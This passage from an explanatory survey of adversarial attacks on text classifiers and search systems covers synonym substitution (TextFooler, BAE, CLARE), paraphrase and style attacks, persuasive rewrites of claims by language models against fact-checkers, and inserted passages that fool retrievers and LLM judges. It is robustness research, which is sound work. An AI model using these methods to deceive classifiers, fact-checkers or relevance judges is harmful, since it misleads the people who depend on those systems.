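5. Submit the remaining versions to the target model. If any of them changes the label, stop and return the one most similar to the original text.
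6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct label and go on to the next word.

The vectors in the second step need special preparation because ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together, since opposites occur in similar contexts. Roth and colleagues give "fast" and "slow" as an example. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted by pulling synonyms together and pushing opposites apart. Jin and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.7, but Morris and colleagues list it as 0.5 for TextFooler.

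Here is how the attack might proceed on the restaurant review, with invented candidates and scores and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.80:

| Word replaced | Candidate | Sentence similarity | Rated negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | terribly | not computed | not queried | Discarded as an adverb |
| terrible | scary | 0.74 | not queried | Discarded as too different |
| terrible | horrible | 0.97 | 93% | Label unchanged |
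| terrible | dreadful | 0.95 | 79% | Label unchanged |
| terrible | horrific | 0.91 | 62% | Label unchanged, but the lowest score, so kept |
| return | revert | 0.85 | 44% | Label changes |
| return | restore | 0.81 | 39% | Label changes |

No replacement for "terrible" changes the label on its own, so the attack keeps "horrific" and moves on to "return". Two candidates for "return" change the label. "Restore" lowers the score further, but "revert" leaves the sentence more similar to the original, so TextFooler returns "The service was horrific and we will not revert". The attack uses 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the candidates.

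To a reader, "revert" is a poor substitute for "return" here because it matches a different sense of the word. Jin and colleagues found that their attack made errors of this kind, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another man. It also made grammatical errors and changes that mattered only for certain tasks. Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely affects the sentiment of a review, but it changes the correct answer if the task is to decide whether "a kid with a red hat is running" implies the altered sentence, since the kid may be a boy.

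The sentence-similarity check removes some bad candidates. Without it, the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction" in one film review. The attack also cut BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews to 6.2% without the check, compared with 11.5% with it.

### Where the replacements come from

A thesaurus is the most obvious source of replacement words. PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency"), a 2019 attack by Ren and others, takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Like DeepWordBug, PWWS ranks words by replacing them with "unknown". Roth and colleagues point out that thesaurus attacks often cannot identify which sense of a word the text uses, so the replacements may read strangely.

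PWWS also replaces names. It swaps a name for another of the same type, such as one city for another, choosing the one that occurs most often in texts with a different label. In a business story, it might replace Frankfurt with the city that appears most often in sports stories. The result can read well, but the swap changes a fact in the story.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) uses HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. It describes each sense of a word separately, but software still has to work out which sense the writer intended.

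TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues use word vectors to choose substitutes, because word vectors cover more words than a hand-made thesaurus. But each word has only one vector for all its senses. The vector for "poor" covers both bad quality and a lack of money, and Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) warn in *BAE* that an attack could therefore replace "poor" with "broke" in a description of a restaurant's service.

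To prevent this, the genetic attack uses a language model to discard candidates that don't fit the surrounding words. Such a filter can make an attack succeed less often. When Li, Zhang and colleagues added one to TextFooler, its success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and from 56.1% to 23.1% on news items, so much of its success had evidently depended on words that looked out of place.

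Three attacks from 2020 produce the candidate words with a masked language model, such as BERT, which learns to predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it. BAE hides a word and takes the model's 50 most likely predictions as candidate replacements. It can also insert a word next to an existing one, or do both.

BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues, only replaces words. It runs BERT over the text once to get candidate replacements for every position. If BERT's tokeniser splits the original word into pieces, the attack combines suggestions for the pieces and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most likely.

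CLARE allows three actions at each position. It can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two neighbouring words into one, so a text of *n* words offers up to 3*n* actions. Each new word *z* has to pass two tests:

p(z | the rest of the text) > k and sim(x, x′) > ℓ

where *p* is the masked model's probability for *z*, *x*′ is the altered text, sim is sentence similarity, and *k* and *ℓ* are thresholds. From the words that pass, CLARE picks the one that gives the correct label the lowest score. Raising the thresholds makes the text more fluent and closer to the original, but the attack succeeds less often.

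Masked models take account of context, so their suggestions usually fit better than those from a thesaurus or fixed vectors. They also rarely produce unusual words that could make a reader suspicious. But Roth and colleagues note that an attacker who uses fixed vectors can store a list of synonyms and reuse it for every text, while a masked model has to produce new suggestions each time.

### Why a masked model can suggest the opposite

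A masked model predicts which words are likely in a gap, and an opposite is often as likely as a synonym. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good", BAE hides "good" and BERT may predict "bad", which is fluent and grammatical but reverses the review. BERT cannot favor words that mean "good" because that word is no longer in its input.

The rest of the text sometimes provides a clue to a missing word. In "The service was ___ and we will not return", the last few words make "excellent" unlikely. "The service was ___" on its own provides no such clue.

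Li, Ma and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving the original word visible to BERT. If "cat" were hidden in their example, "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, so keeping it visible helps BERT suggest words closer to its meaning. BERT still does not reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, so the attack removes known antonyms when the task is sentiment classification. The researchers acknowledge that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through.

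BAE relies on two filters to catch these words. The part-of-speech filter cannot stop "bad" from replacing "good", since both are adjectives. The sentence-similarity filter may also fail, because "the food was good" and "the food was bad" share three of their four words. CLARE's merge action could also reverse a sentence's meaning. Merging "not return" into "return" would change "we will not return" to "we will return", which is fluent and differs from the original by one word, so only the similarity threshold could reject it.

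When an attack mistakenly replaces a word with its opposite and the classifier correctly changes its label, an automatic test still counts the attack as a success. This is one reason these studies also asked people to judge the texts.

### Searching the combinations

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) gives a formal definition of the texts that such an attack can reach. For a text of *N* words, where S(wᵢ) is the set of permitted synonyms of *w*ᵢ, the set is

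S_adv(x) = { ⟨w₁′, …, w_N′⟩ : wᵢ′ ∈ S(wᵢ) ∪ {wᵢ} }

The attacker can keep each word or replace it with one of its synonyms. Certifying that a model is robust to these substitutions requires proving that it gives the same label to every text they can produce.

The set grows very quickly with the length of the text. If a text has 20 words and each has 10 synonyms, there are 11 options at every position, which makes

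11²⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰ texts.

Testing every combination of substitutions would take about 21,000 years at a billion queries a second. Limiting the number of changes greatly reduces the total, but about 50 million texts remain if the attacker may change at most four of the 20 words.

A greedy search such as TextFooler's avoids most of this work. It needs 20 queries to rank the words and at most 200 to try every synonym once, about 220 in all. It saves queries by never reconsidering a choice, so it can miss a successful combination. In the restaurant example, it kept "horrific" because that word lowered the score most on its own. The search would have failed if the label could have been changed only by combining "dreadful" with a later replacement.

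Beam search keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step, so it might keep both "dreadful" and "horrific". Greedy search is the special case that keeps only one, and it needs fewer queries.

A genetic algorithm works on a population of complete texts. Alzantot and colleagues start with 60 altered versions of the original. To make each one, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the vector space. It takes that word's eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the context and inserts the one that most raises the score of the label the attacker wants.

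Each version's score for that label is its fitness. If the fittest version has not changed the label, the attack keeps it for the next generation and fills the remaining places by combining pairs of versions. Fitter versions are more likely to become parents. One parent might contain "horrific" and the other "revert". Their child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, so it may contain both replacements. The attack then changes one more word in the child and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

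On long film reviews, the genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler version, which replaced words one at a time without a population, succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. This shows that a population helps, but it does not show that genetic search beats greedy search like TextFooler's, because the simpler version picked words at random instead of ranking them by importance.

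Particle swarm search also works on many texts at once. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) describes an attack that replaces words with others that readers can link to them through a chain of associations, and explains how to adapt particle swarm search to language. Each particle's position is a complete text, and its velocity is a list of probabilities, one for each word, that the word will change. The search stores the best text each particle has found and the best found by any particle. Particles tend to move towards these texts while also making random changes.

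In the same comparison that tested ranking methods, Roth and colleagues report that swarm search reliably found good solutions but used many queries. Beam search had a high success rate and used relatively few queries on short texts.

### What the original papers measured

The first results came from small models. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network with 128 units that classified film reviews, and a simple network that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The attack succeeded only 70% of the time on the second task, even though it could change up to 25% of the words, compared with 20% for the reviews. They attribute this to the sentences' average length of nine words, which left few places to make a change.

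Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT and two older kinds of network. On long film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words. BERT was more robust but still not safe. Its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, and the attack had to change 6.1% of the words. On news articles, the researchers found it easy to make a real article look fake to the model and much harder to make a fake one look real.

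Later papers that used TextFooler as a baseline reported considerably different results for it. The table gives attack success rates against BERT classifiers trained on Yelp reviews. All figures except CLARE's and its baseline's follow from the accuracies the papers report before and after the attack.

| Attack | Success rate | TextFooler in the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, in its own paper | 93% | – |
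| BERT-Attack | 95% | 93% |
| BAE, replacing words only | 67% | 72% |
| BAE, replacing and then inserting | 87% | 72% |
| CLARE | 80% | 77% |

The same attack succeeded between 72% and 93% of the time on the same kind of text. The papers used different samples and different copies of BERT, and their limits on sentence similarity may also have differed. Li, Zhang and colleagues, for example, used only texts of up to 100 words. In their tests, BERT-Attack succeeded 72% of the time and did worse than TextFooler, although it had done slightly better than TextFooler in its own paper. Success rates from the attacks' original papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking them.

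The difference in the share of words changed is more consistent. Li, Ma and colleagues found that BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words in Yelp reviews, compared with 12.8% for TextFooler. Li, Zhang and colleagues reported 10.7% and 16.6%, respectively. Substitutions that take account of context seem to let an attack succeed with fewer edits.

When BAE could only replace words, it was sometimes weaker than TextFooler against BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggested that this was because the masked model and the classifier both started from the same BERT parameters, so words from the first might do little to disturb the second. Other studies do not support this well. BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack BERT, but it did better than TextFooler in its own paper. Alajmi and colleagues describe a 2024 study that took replacements from AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT. The attack lowered AraBERT's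 own accuracy by about 27% and that of two older kinds of network by about 5%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing attacks on small classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack called GAversary, which stores each altered text as a short list of positions and replacement words. To change a word, GAversary hides it, uses up to four words on each side to estimate a vector for the gap, and considers the words whose vectors are nearest to that estimate. It then chooses the one that moves the model furthest towards the wrong label.

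The researchers tested GAversary against convolutional, recurrent and BERT classifiers from the TextAttack library. On short film reviews, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. BAE cut it to 36.5%, and A2T, an attack that ranks words by their gradients, cut it to 59.8%. All three attacks were much weaker on news items, where BERT's accuracy was 73.2% under GAversary, 81.6% under BAE and 82.9% under A2T.

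These figures do not show that GAversary has the better search method. It changed 20.7% of the words in the film reviews, against 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T, and it did not require substitutes to match the original word's part of speech or keep the sentence similar to the original. Morris and colleagues had shown that looser constraints alone can make one attack look better than another. GAversary also sometimes replaced "the" with "per", although its design excludes stop words. The paper gives two different population sizes, 60 in the method description and 20 in the settings list, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

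It is also unclear whether the new attack improves on TextFooler, which the researchers did not test. In 2019, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on the same collection of film reviews to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. The two attacks targeted different copies of BERT, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of progress since 2019.

Alajmi and colleagues tested five BERT-type models that classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. Changing conjunctions lowered accuracy by up to 58%, yet the altered tweets still scored as very similar to the originals on automatic measures. English attacks such as TextFooler usually skip conjunctions because these words count as stop words. The result suggests that skipping stop words, which protects the grammar of the altered text, may also leave some of a model's weaknesses undetected.

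All these measurements are of small classifiers trained for one task. The BERT model that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, fewer than the smallest Qwen model in the spelling tests. The success rates therefore do not show how often a synonym would change the answer of a large chatbot in 2026.

Using these attacks on a chatbot also requires a new way to score candidate changes. TextFooler relies on the probability of each label, but a chatbot's user often sees only text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead uses the confidence that a language model states in its answer. It adapts TextFooler and TextBugger to look for changes that lower this confidence. These changes can be made to the user's question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the worked examples that accompany the question.

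One version tries five synonyms for a word and keeps whichever lowers the chatbot's stated confidence most, if any does. It can also delete the word or swap it with its neighbour. The stated confidence gives the attacker a number to guide the search, but it may fall from 90% to 60% without changing the chatbot's answer, so the attack can succeed by its own goal function without producing a wrong answer.

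## How do paraphrases and changes of syntax mislead a model?

A paraphrase attack rewrites a whole sentence, so the word order, grammatical construction and length can all change at once. For example, "The service was terrible and we will not return" can become "We will not be going back after such terrible service", which keeps only five of the nine original words and puts them in a different order.

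Most good paraphrases would exceed a cap on edit distance or on the share of words replaced. The attacker also cannot list the candidates in advance by choosing synonyms for each position in the sentence, because a paraphrase does not keep the positions. The main remaining constraint is that the new sentence must mean the same as the old one, though attackers usually also want it to read like ordinary prose.

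A paraphrase can mislead a classifier even when it keeps nearly every word. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labelled the first version correctly and the second incorrectly. They point out that training data often contain little variety in phrasing. When a construction is rare in the training data, a classifier has little chance to learn that it does not affect the label.

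### Paraphrasing to a chosen structure

To produce such sentences automatically, Iyyer and colleagues built a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which takes a sentence and a target structure and writes a paraphrase with that structure. They trained it on sentence pairs from back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back again. Here, a program had translated the Czech half of a large English–Czech collection into English, which gave more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, most with the same meaning in different words.

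The researchers then used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to describe the structure of each sentence as a tree. During training, the network received the first sentence of a pair and the tree of the second, and had to write the second sentence. It writes one token at a time, and its internal state at step *t* is

hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁; aₜ; zₜ])

where LSTM is a kind of recurrent network and wₜ₋₁ is the vector of the previous token. The vector aₜ summarises the parts of the original sentence that matter most at this step, and zₜ does the same for the target tree. When the researchers left out zₜ, the network often just swapped a few words and kept the original structure.

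A full parse tree is tedious to specify, so the attacker supplies only its top two levels, called a template. The template for "She drove home" is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full tree that suits the input. The researchers used the 20 most common templates and discarded paraphrases that had too little in common with the original.

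To attack a classifier, they chose ten of these templates at random and wrote a paraphrase for each. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. For comparison, they tried ten ordinary back-translations of each sentence. Crowdworkers then labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases from each method to check how many still fit the original label.

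| Task | Method | Sentences broken | Paraphrases still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Film reviews | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Inference | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Inference | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

If the validity rates apply to every broken sentence, SCPN produced valid adversarial examples for about 32% of the film reviews and back-translation for about 14%. Control over syntax therefore helped considerably, even though SCPN produced the requested template only about half the time. The classifiers were small recurrent networks, so these results are weak evidence about larger models. Retraining on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the share of broken sentences to 31.4% for reviews and 19.8% for inference, but the researchers tested this only with the same set of templates.

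### Turning single failures into rules

One paraphrase that fools a model does not show whether the model has a general weakness. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore turns individual failures into search-and-replace rules that apply to many sentences.

Their method first paraphrases a sentence by translating it into Portuguese and French and back. It scores each candidate *x*′ by

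S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that the round trip turns *x* into *x*′. Dividing by the probability of getting *x* itself back makes scores comparable between sentences. Without this step, a sentence with many good paraphrases would divide its probability among them, and each would look worse than the only good paraphrase of another sentence. The method tries candidates on the model until the prediction changes or the score falls below a threshold, which the researchers set using crowdworkers' judgments.

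Suppose changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" produces a wrong answer. The method generates several rules from this case. A broad rule replaces "What" with "Which" everywhere, and a narrower one does so only before a noun. The broad rule would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", so the method discards it. It keeps rules that preserve meaning at least 90% of the time by its own score, then picks a small set that causes as many different mistakes as possible. A person then decides which of these to accept.

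Some of the rules make tiny changes. Doubling the question mark made a reading-comprehension model fail on 3% of the questions it had answered correctly. For a model that answers questions about pictures, replacing "color" with "colour" made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong, and replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun made 3.9% wrong. No question in that model's training data began with "Which".

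The researchers also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write rules. These rules changed about 3% of the correct predictions to wrong ones, both on questions about pictures and on film reviews. The automatically generated rules that the same people accepted did so for 14.2% of the correct predictions on picture questions and 10.9% on film reviews. Checking those rules also took less time than writing new ones.

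The automatic rules needed human checking, because the experts accepted on average only 8.7 of 20 for picture questions, compared with 17.3 of 20 for reviews. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned a question about what was on something into one about what was in it.

An attacker can apply a finished rule to new sentences without querying the model to find a paraphrase for each one. However, many of the rules hardly differ from word substitutions, such as replacing "movie" with "film". Ribeiro and colleagues explain that paraphrasing by translation tends to preserve sentence structure. Their automatic paraphrases of film reviews differed from the originals by an average of nine characters, compared with 43 for paraphrases by crowdworkers who tried to fool the same model.

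### Changing the style

A rewrite can also change a text's style. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers by rewriting sentences in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They used an existing system that paraphrases a sentence into neutral language, then rewrites it with a model trained to write in the chosen style.

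The attack tests versions of the text in different styles on the target classifier. If several versions fool it, the attack keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. If none does, the attack generates new versions in the same styles, up to a limit of 50 queries.

Against BERT, this attack succeeded on 91.5% of film reviews, 58.4% of news items and 51.3% of texts from a hate-speech dataset. With the same query limit, SCPN succeeded on 52.8%, 33.0% and 6.6%. Qi and colleagues suspect that both attacks did worst on hate speech because the classifier relied on abusive words that are hard to paraphrase.

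The success rate on film reviews overstates how often the attack produced valid adversarial examples. The researchers chose their rewriting system partly because they expected it to preserve sentiment, but annotators who examined 200 successful rewrites found that only 49.5% had the same sentiment as the original. If that share applies to the attack on BERT, about 45% of the reviews had a valid adversarial example.

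### Rewriting with a language model

With large language models, an attacker doesn't need a specialised paraphrase network and can describe the desired rewrite in plain words. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* against systems that search for evidence about a claim and then classify it as true or false. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, to rewrite claims using persuasion techniques such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. They told it to keep the facts the same and the length within 20% of the original.

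The researchers also altered the same claims in six simpler ways. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, when given each claim with the correct evidence from Wikipedia. The claims in FEVER are shorter than those in FEVEROUS.

| Change to the claim | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Synonyms | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Typos | 86.9% | 87.7% |
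| Swapped words | 92.9% | 89.4% |
| Back-translation | 92.2% | 88.5% |
| Informal style | 90.1% | 87.5% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Persuasive rewrite, random technique | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Persuasive rewrite, worst of 15 techniques | 16.4% | 25.0% |

A neutral paraphrase did less harm than synonyms or typos, so rewriting a whole sentence does not by itself make an attack strong. Persuasive rewriting did more harm than all the simpler changes, even when the technique was chosen at random. The last row is not comparable with the others because its attacker could test 15 rewrites of each claim and keep the most damaging, while the simpler methods had one attempt. A synonym attack that searches for the best replacements, as TextFooler does, might have done much better than the random synonyms in the table.

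Vague wording was the most effective technique. One rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months". Such rewrites made the classifier accept 38% of the false FEVER claims it had previously rejected, even though it had the correct evidence.

They also made the evidence harder to find. The share of the correct Wikipedia pages that appeared among the top five search results fell by 54 percentage points for keyword search and by 44 points for vector search. One rewrite can therefore damage both the search and the classifier in a fact-checking system, because both use the wording of the claim.

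Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, use two language models to attack a system that returns only "true" or "false" for each claim. The first model rewrites the claim, and the rewrite must pass automatic checks that it is similar to the original, makes the same core assertion and reads coherently. If the rewrite fails a check or does not change the verdict, the second model revises the first model's instructions. The attack is limited to ten queries per claim.

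This attack succeeded on between 20% and 40% of claims against modern fact-checking systems built on large language models, and on 97% against an older system. Without the second language model, it still succeeded on between 15% and 36% of claims against the modern systems, so most of the effect came from the rewriting.

Character-level and word-level attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the modern systems. But these methods need a model's scores, which the systems did not reveal, so the researchers had to build the attacks on substitute models. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven. It shows that rewriting works better when the scores are hidden, but not that it would still work better if every attack had access to them.

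### Which way a rewrite pushes the label

The same kind of rewriting can be much better at making a classifier reject true claims than at making it accept false ones. In tests by Leite and colleagues, a random persuasive rewrite made the RoBERTa classifier accept only 7% of the false FEVER claims it had previously rejected, but reject 39% of the true claims it had previously accepted. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 4% and 45%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from true claims, which makes the attack more useful for discrediting accurate reports than for spreading false ones.

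An experiment comparing human and machine attackers found an even larger difference. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that labels written accounts of events as truthful or deceptive. Its accuracy was 78% on unaltered accounts. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

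In a two-by-two experiment, human participants or the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote truthful or deceptive accounts. Each attacker had to make one account look like the opposite kind without changing its meaning or adding or removing more than 20 words. Attackers could modify the account up to ten times and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each modification. The researchers used only accounts that the classifier had originally labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

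The researchers started with 330 attempts from people and 330 from Llama. They excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 attempts in which Llama shortened the text too much. They also removed the 70 human attempts that separate raters scored lowest for preserving meaning, leaving 223 human attempts and 278 from Llama.

| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a truthful account look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
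| Make a deceptive account look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |

People did about equally well in both directions, while Llama was very good at one task and almost always failed at the other. Averaging Llama's two rates gives about 47%, which makes it look only slightly worse than people. Pfründer and colleagues correctly predicted that people would be better at making true accounts look deceptive. They also expected people to need fewer attempts than Llama, but people needed 46% more to reach their best result.

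Analysis of the texts suggests that people deliberately used signs of deception, while Llama made general changes that the classifier associated with truth. Llama may therefore have succeeded in making deceptive accounts look truthful because its usual way of rewriting happened to suit that goal. It had no examples to follow, and a model with better instructions might do better at making truthful accounts look deceptive.

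### Does the rewritten text still deserve its label?

The main objection to these results is that a rewrite can change the emphasis of a text or remove evidence for its label, so a model that then gives a different answer may be right. In one example from Iyyer and colleagues, a film review began with the words "moody, heartbreaking" and called the characters "entirely convincing". The paraphrase left out the first two words and "entirely", which removed much of the praise. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that style transfer may also change the correct label in poisoning attacks that use a style as their trigger.

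Vague wording can make a false claim true. If a siege lasted 47 days, the claim "The siege lasted 50 days" is false, but "The siege lasted approximately one and a half months" is true, so a fact-checker would be correct to change its verdict.

People can judge the successful rewrites and discount the invalid ones, but the share they accept depends partly on the model under attack. Suppose that 10 out of 100 paraphrases reverse the sentiment of a review. Measured against the original labels, a classifier that labels those ten correctly but makes mistakes on 30 of the others will appear to fail 40 times, and 25% of those failures will be invalid. A better classifier that makes only ten mistakes will appear to fail 20 times, and half of those failures will be invalid, so the same paraphrases make the attack look less valid against the better classifier.

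This may help explain why SCPN's validity on film reviews was 77% in its original paper but only 43% in the tests by Qi and colleagues, who used it against more recent models. The two studies also measured validity differently, because workers in the first labeled the paraphrase, while annotators in the second judged whether it had the same sentiment as the original.

Leite and colleagues argue that persuasion works by changing emphasis, so they require a rewritten claim to keep its correct label but not its exact meaning. To check this, an annotator compared 690 rewritten claims with the evidence without seeing the originals. They then dropped eight of their 23 techniques, including appeals to fear, which kept the correct label only 7% of the time. With the remaining 15 techniques, 90% of the checked claims kept their label, 1.6% switched to the opposite label, and the evidence was inconclusive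 for the rest.

That check is less reassuring about an attacker who picks the worst of 15 rewrites than about random rewrites. If each technique fails independently at the rate found in the check, about 79% of claims will have at least one rewrite that does not keep the claim's label. The attacker may often pick that rewrite, because it is more likely to change the classifier's answer. Invalid rewrites cannot explain the whole result, since the attack made the classifier reject virtually all the true FEVER claims it had previously accepted, including any whose 15 rewrites were all valid. The result for false claims, 76% of which the attack got accepted, is more doubtful.

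The objection applies differently to the deception experiment. Rewording an invented story cannot make it true, because truthfulness depends on what happened. But a true story can become partly false if the person or model rewriting it invents details. The raters judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original, so they could easily have missed small additions.

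## How do inserted and newly generated texts mislead a model?

An attacker can add something to an existing text instead of rewording it, as in the restaurant review that ended with a sentence about a film. An attacker can also find a single phrase that causes errors in almost any text it joins, write a completely new text, or have a model generate one. In all these cases, comparing the text with an original does little to show whether the attack is fair, and sometimes there is no original.

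### A sentence added to a passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a passage. They used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a string of words from the paragraph. Their attack adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but does not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the attack builds the sentence in four steps:

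1. Software changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with others that have similar vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a false answer of the same grammatical type as the true one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
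4. Five crowdworkers correct the statement independently, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

The attack tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler form adds a randomly chosen approved sentence and needs no access to the model. Another form adds an ungrammatical string of ten words. A search builds the string from common words and words in the question, keeping whichever words most reduce the model's expected score. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

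| Text added | Four models | Sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 75 | 93 |
| Worst approved sentence | 31 | 36 | 80 |
| One random approved sentence | 43 | 47 | 89 |
| Ten words, including words from the question | 7 | – | – |
| Ten common words | 46 | – | – |

People's scores fell by 13 points in the second row, but most of that drop probably wasn't caused by the added sentences. In this version of the attack, each question's score is the worst of up to five results, so ordinary mistakes also lower it. With one random sentence, people lost only 3 points. When people made a new mistake, they took their answer from the added sentence 27% of the time, compared with 97% for the models.

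Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability: the model fails to react to a change that should matter, whereas synonym attacks exploit its sensitivity to changes that should not. The models mostly seem to have relied on matching words from the question. They were more likely to withstand the attack when the paragraph repeated an exact phrase from the question, or when the question was short, because changing one word of a long question leaves many others to match.

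Alsmadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, classes adding a distracting sentence as a sentence-level attack, a type he says is usually based on paraphrasing. This grouping obscures an important difference, because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of its source, while a distracting sentence must not answer the question.

Training on inserted distractor sentences gave one model only narrow protection. Its score under the attack rose from 35 to 70, but dropped to 39 when the researchers moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes later tests with more varied distractors, and with longer ones like those in real exams. A second version of SQuAD added questions with no answer in the paragraph, which also exposes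 models that simply choose the closest match.

### Text inserted into documents that a search system reads

The same weakness matters in search, where the system reads documents that strangers have written. Many search systems use language models in stages. A retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A reranker then reads each of those passages together with the query and reorders the passages. A large language model may also act as a judge, grading each passage's relevance.

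*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tests five retrievers, four rerankers and two judges. The attacker adds one passage to the collection and wants it to rank highly even though it contains unrelated content. One method copies the passage that scores highest for a query and inserts a random sentence into the copy. Each range below covers the models of one type.

| Model | Where the sentence goes | Copy ranks first | Copy ranks in the top five |
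|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievers | Start | 3–10% | 33–66% |
| Retrievers | End | 7–23% | 54–84% |
| Rerankers | Start | 0–7% | 42–74% |
| Rerankers | End | 1–17% | 88–97% |

Ranking in the top five is weak evidence of a fault, because the altered copy still contains whatever made the original relevant. The evidence is stronger if the copy ranks first, since it has outscored the cleaner passage it came from.

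The judges graded passages from 0 to 3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a perfect 3 to 53% of the passages that began with one random sentence and 56% of those that began with two. In a comparison that matched sentence lengths, hateful sentences lowered the share from 63% to 41%, but they usually did not weaken the attack against retrievers and rerankers.

The other method inserts the query into unrelated text, much as website owners once stuffed pages with keywords. A jumble of words preceded by three copies of the query ranked first for 23–48% of queries with the retrievers and 20–39% with the rerankers. These models, like those Jia and Liang tested, gave too much weight to shared words. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake, so a judge that resists one kind of insertion can still be vulnerable to another.

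Larger models were not reliably safer. When the altered copy began with a random sentence, the larger of two related retrievers ranked it first for 8.7% of queries and the smaller for 2.5%. GPT-4o gave perfect scores to altered passages more than twice as often as the much smaller Llama 3.1 did.

The attacker does not need to find a high-ranking passage to copy. When GPT-4o wrote a relevant passage of about 100 words and the attacker put a random sentence in front of it, the result ranked first for 15–39% of queries across the retrievers. The GPT-4o judge gave 99% of these passages a perfect score, but this may be partly because GPT-4o had also written them. Llama gave only 0.4% a perfect score, but gave 95% at least a 2.

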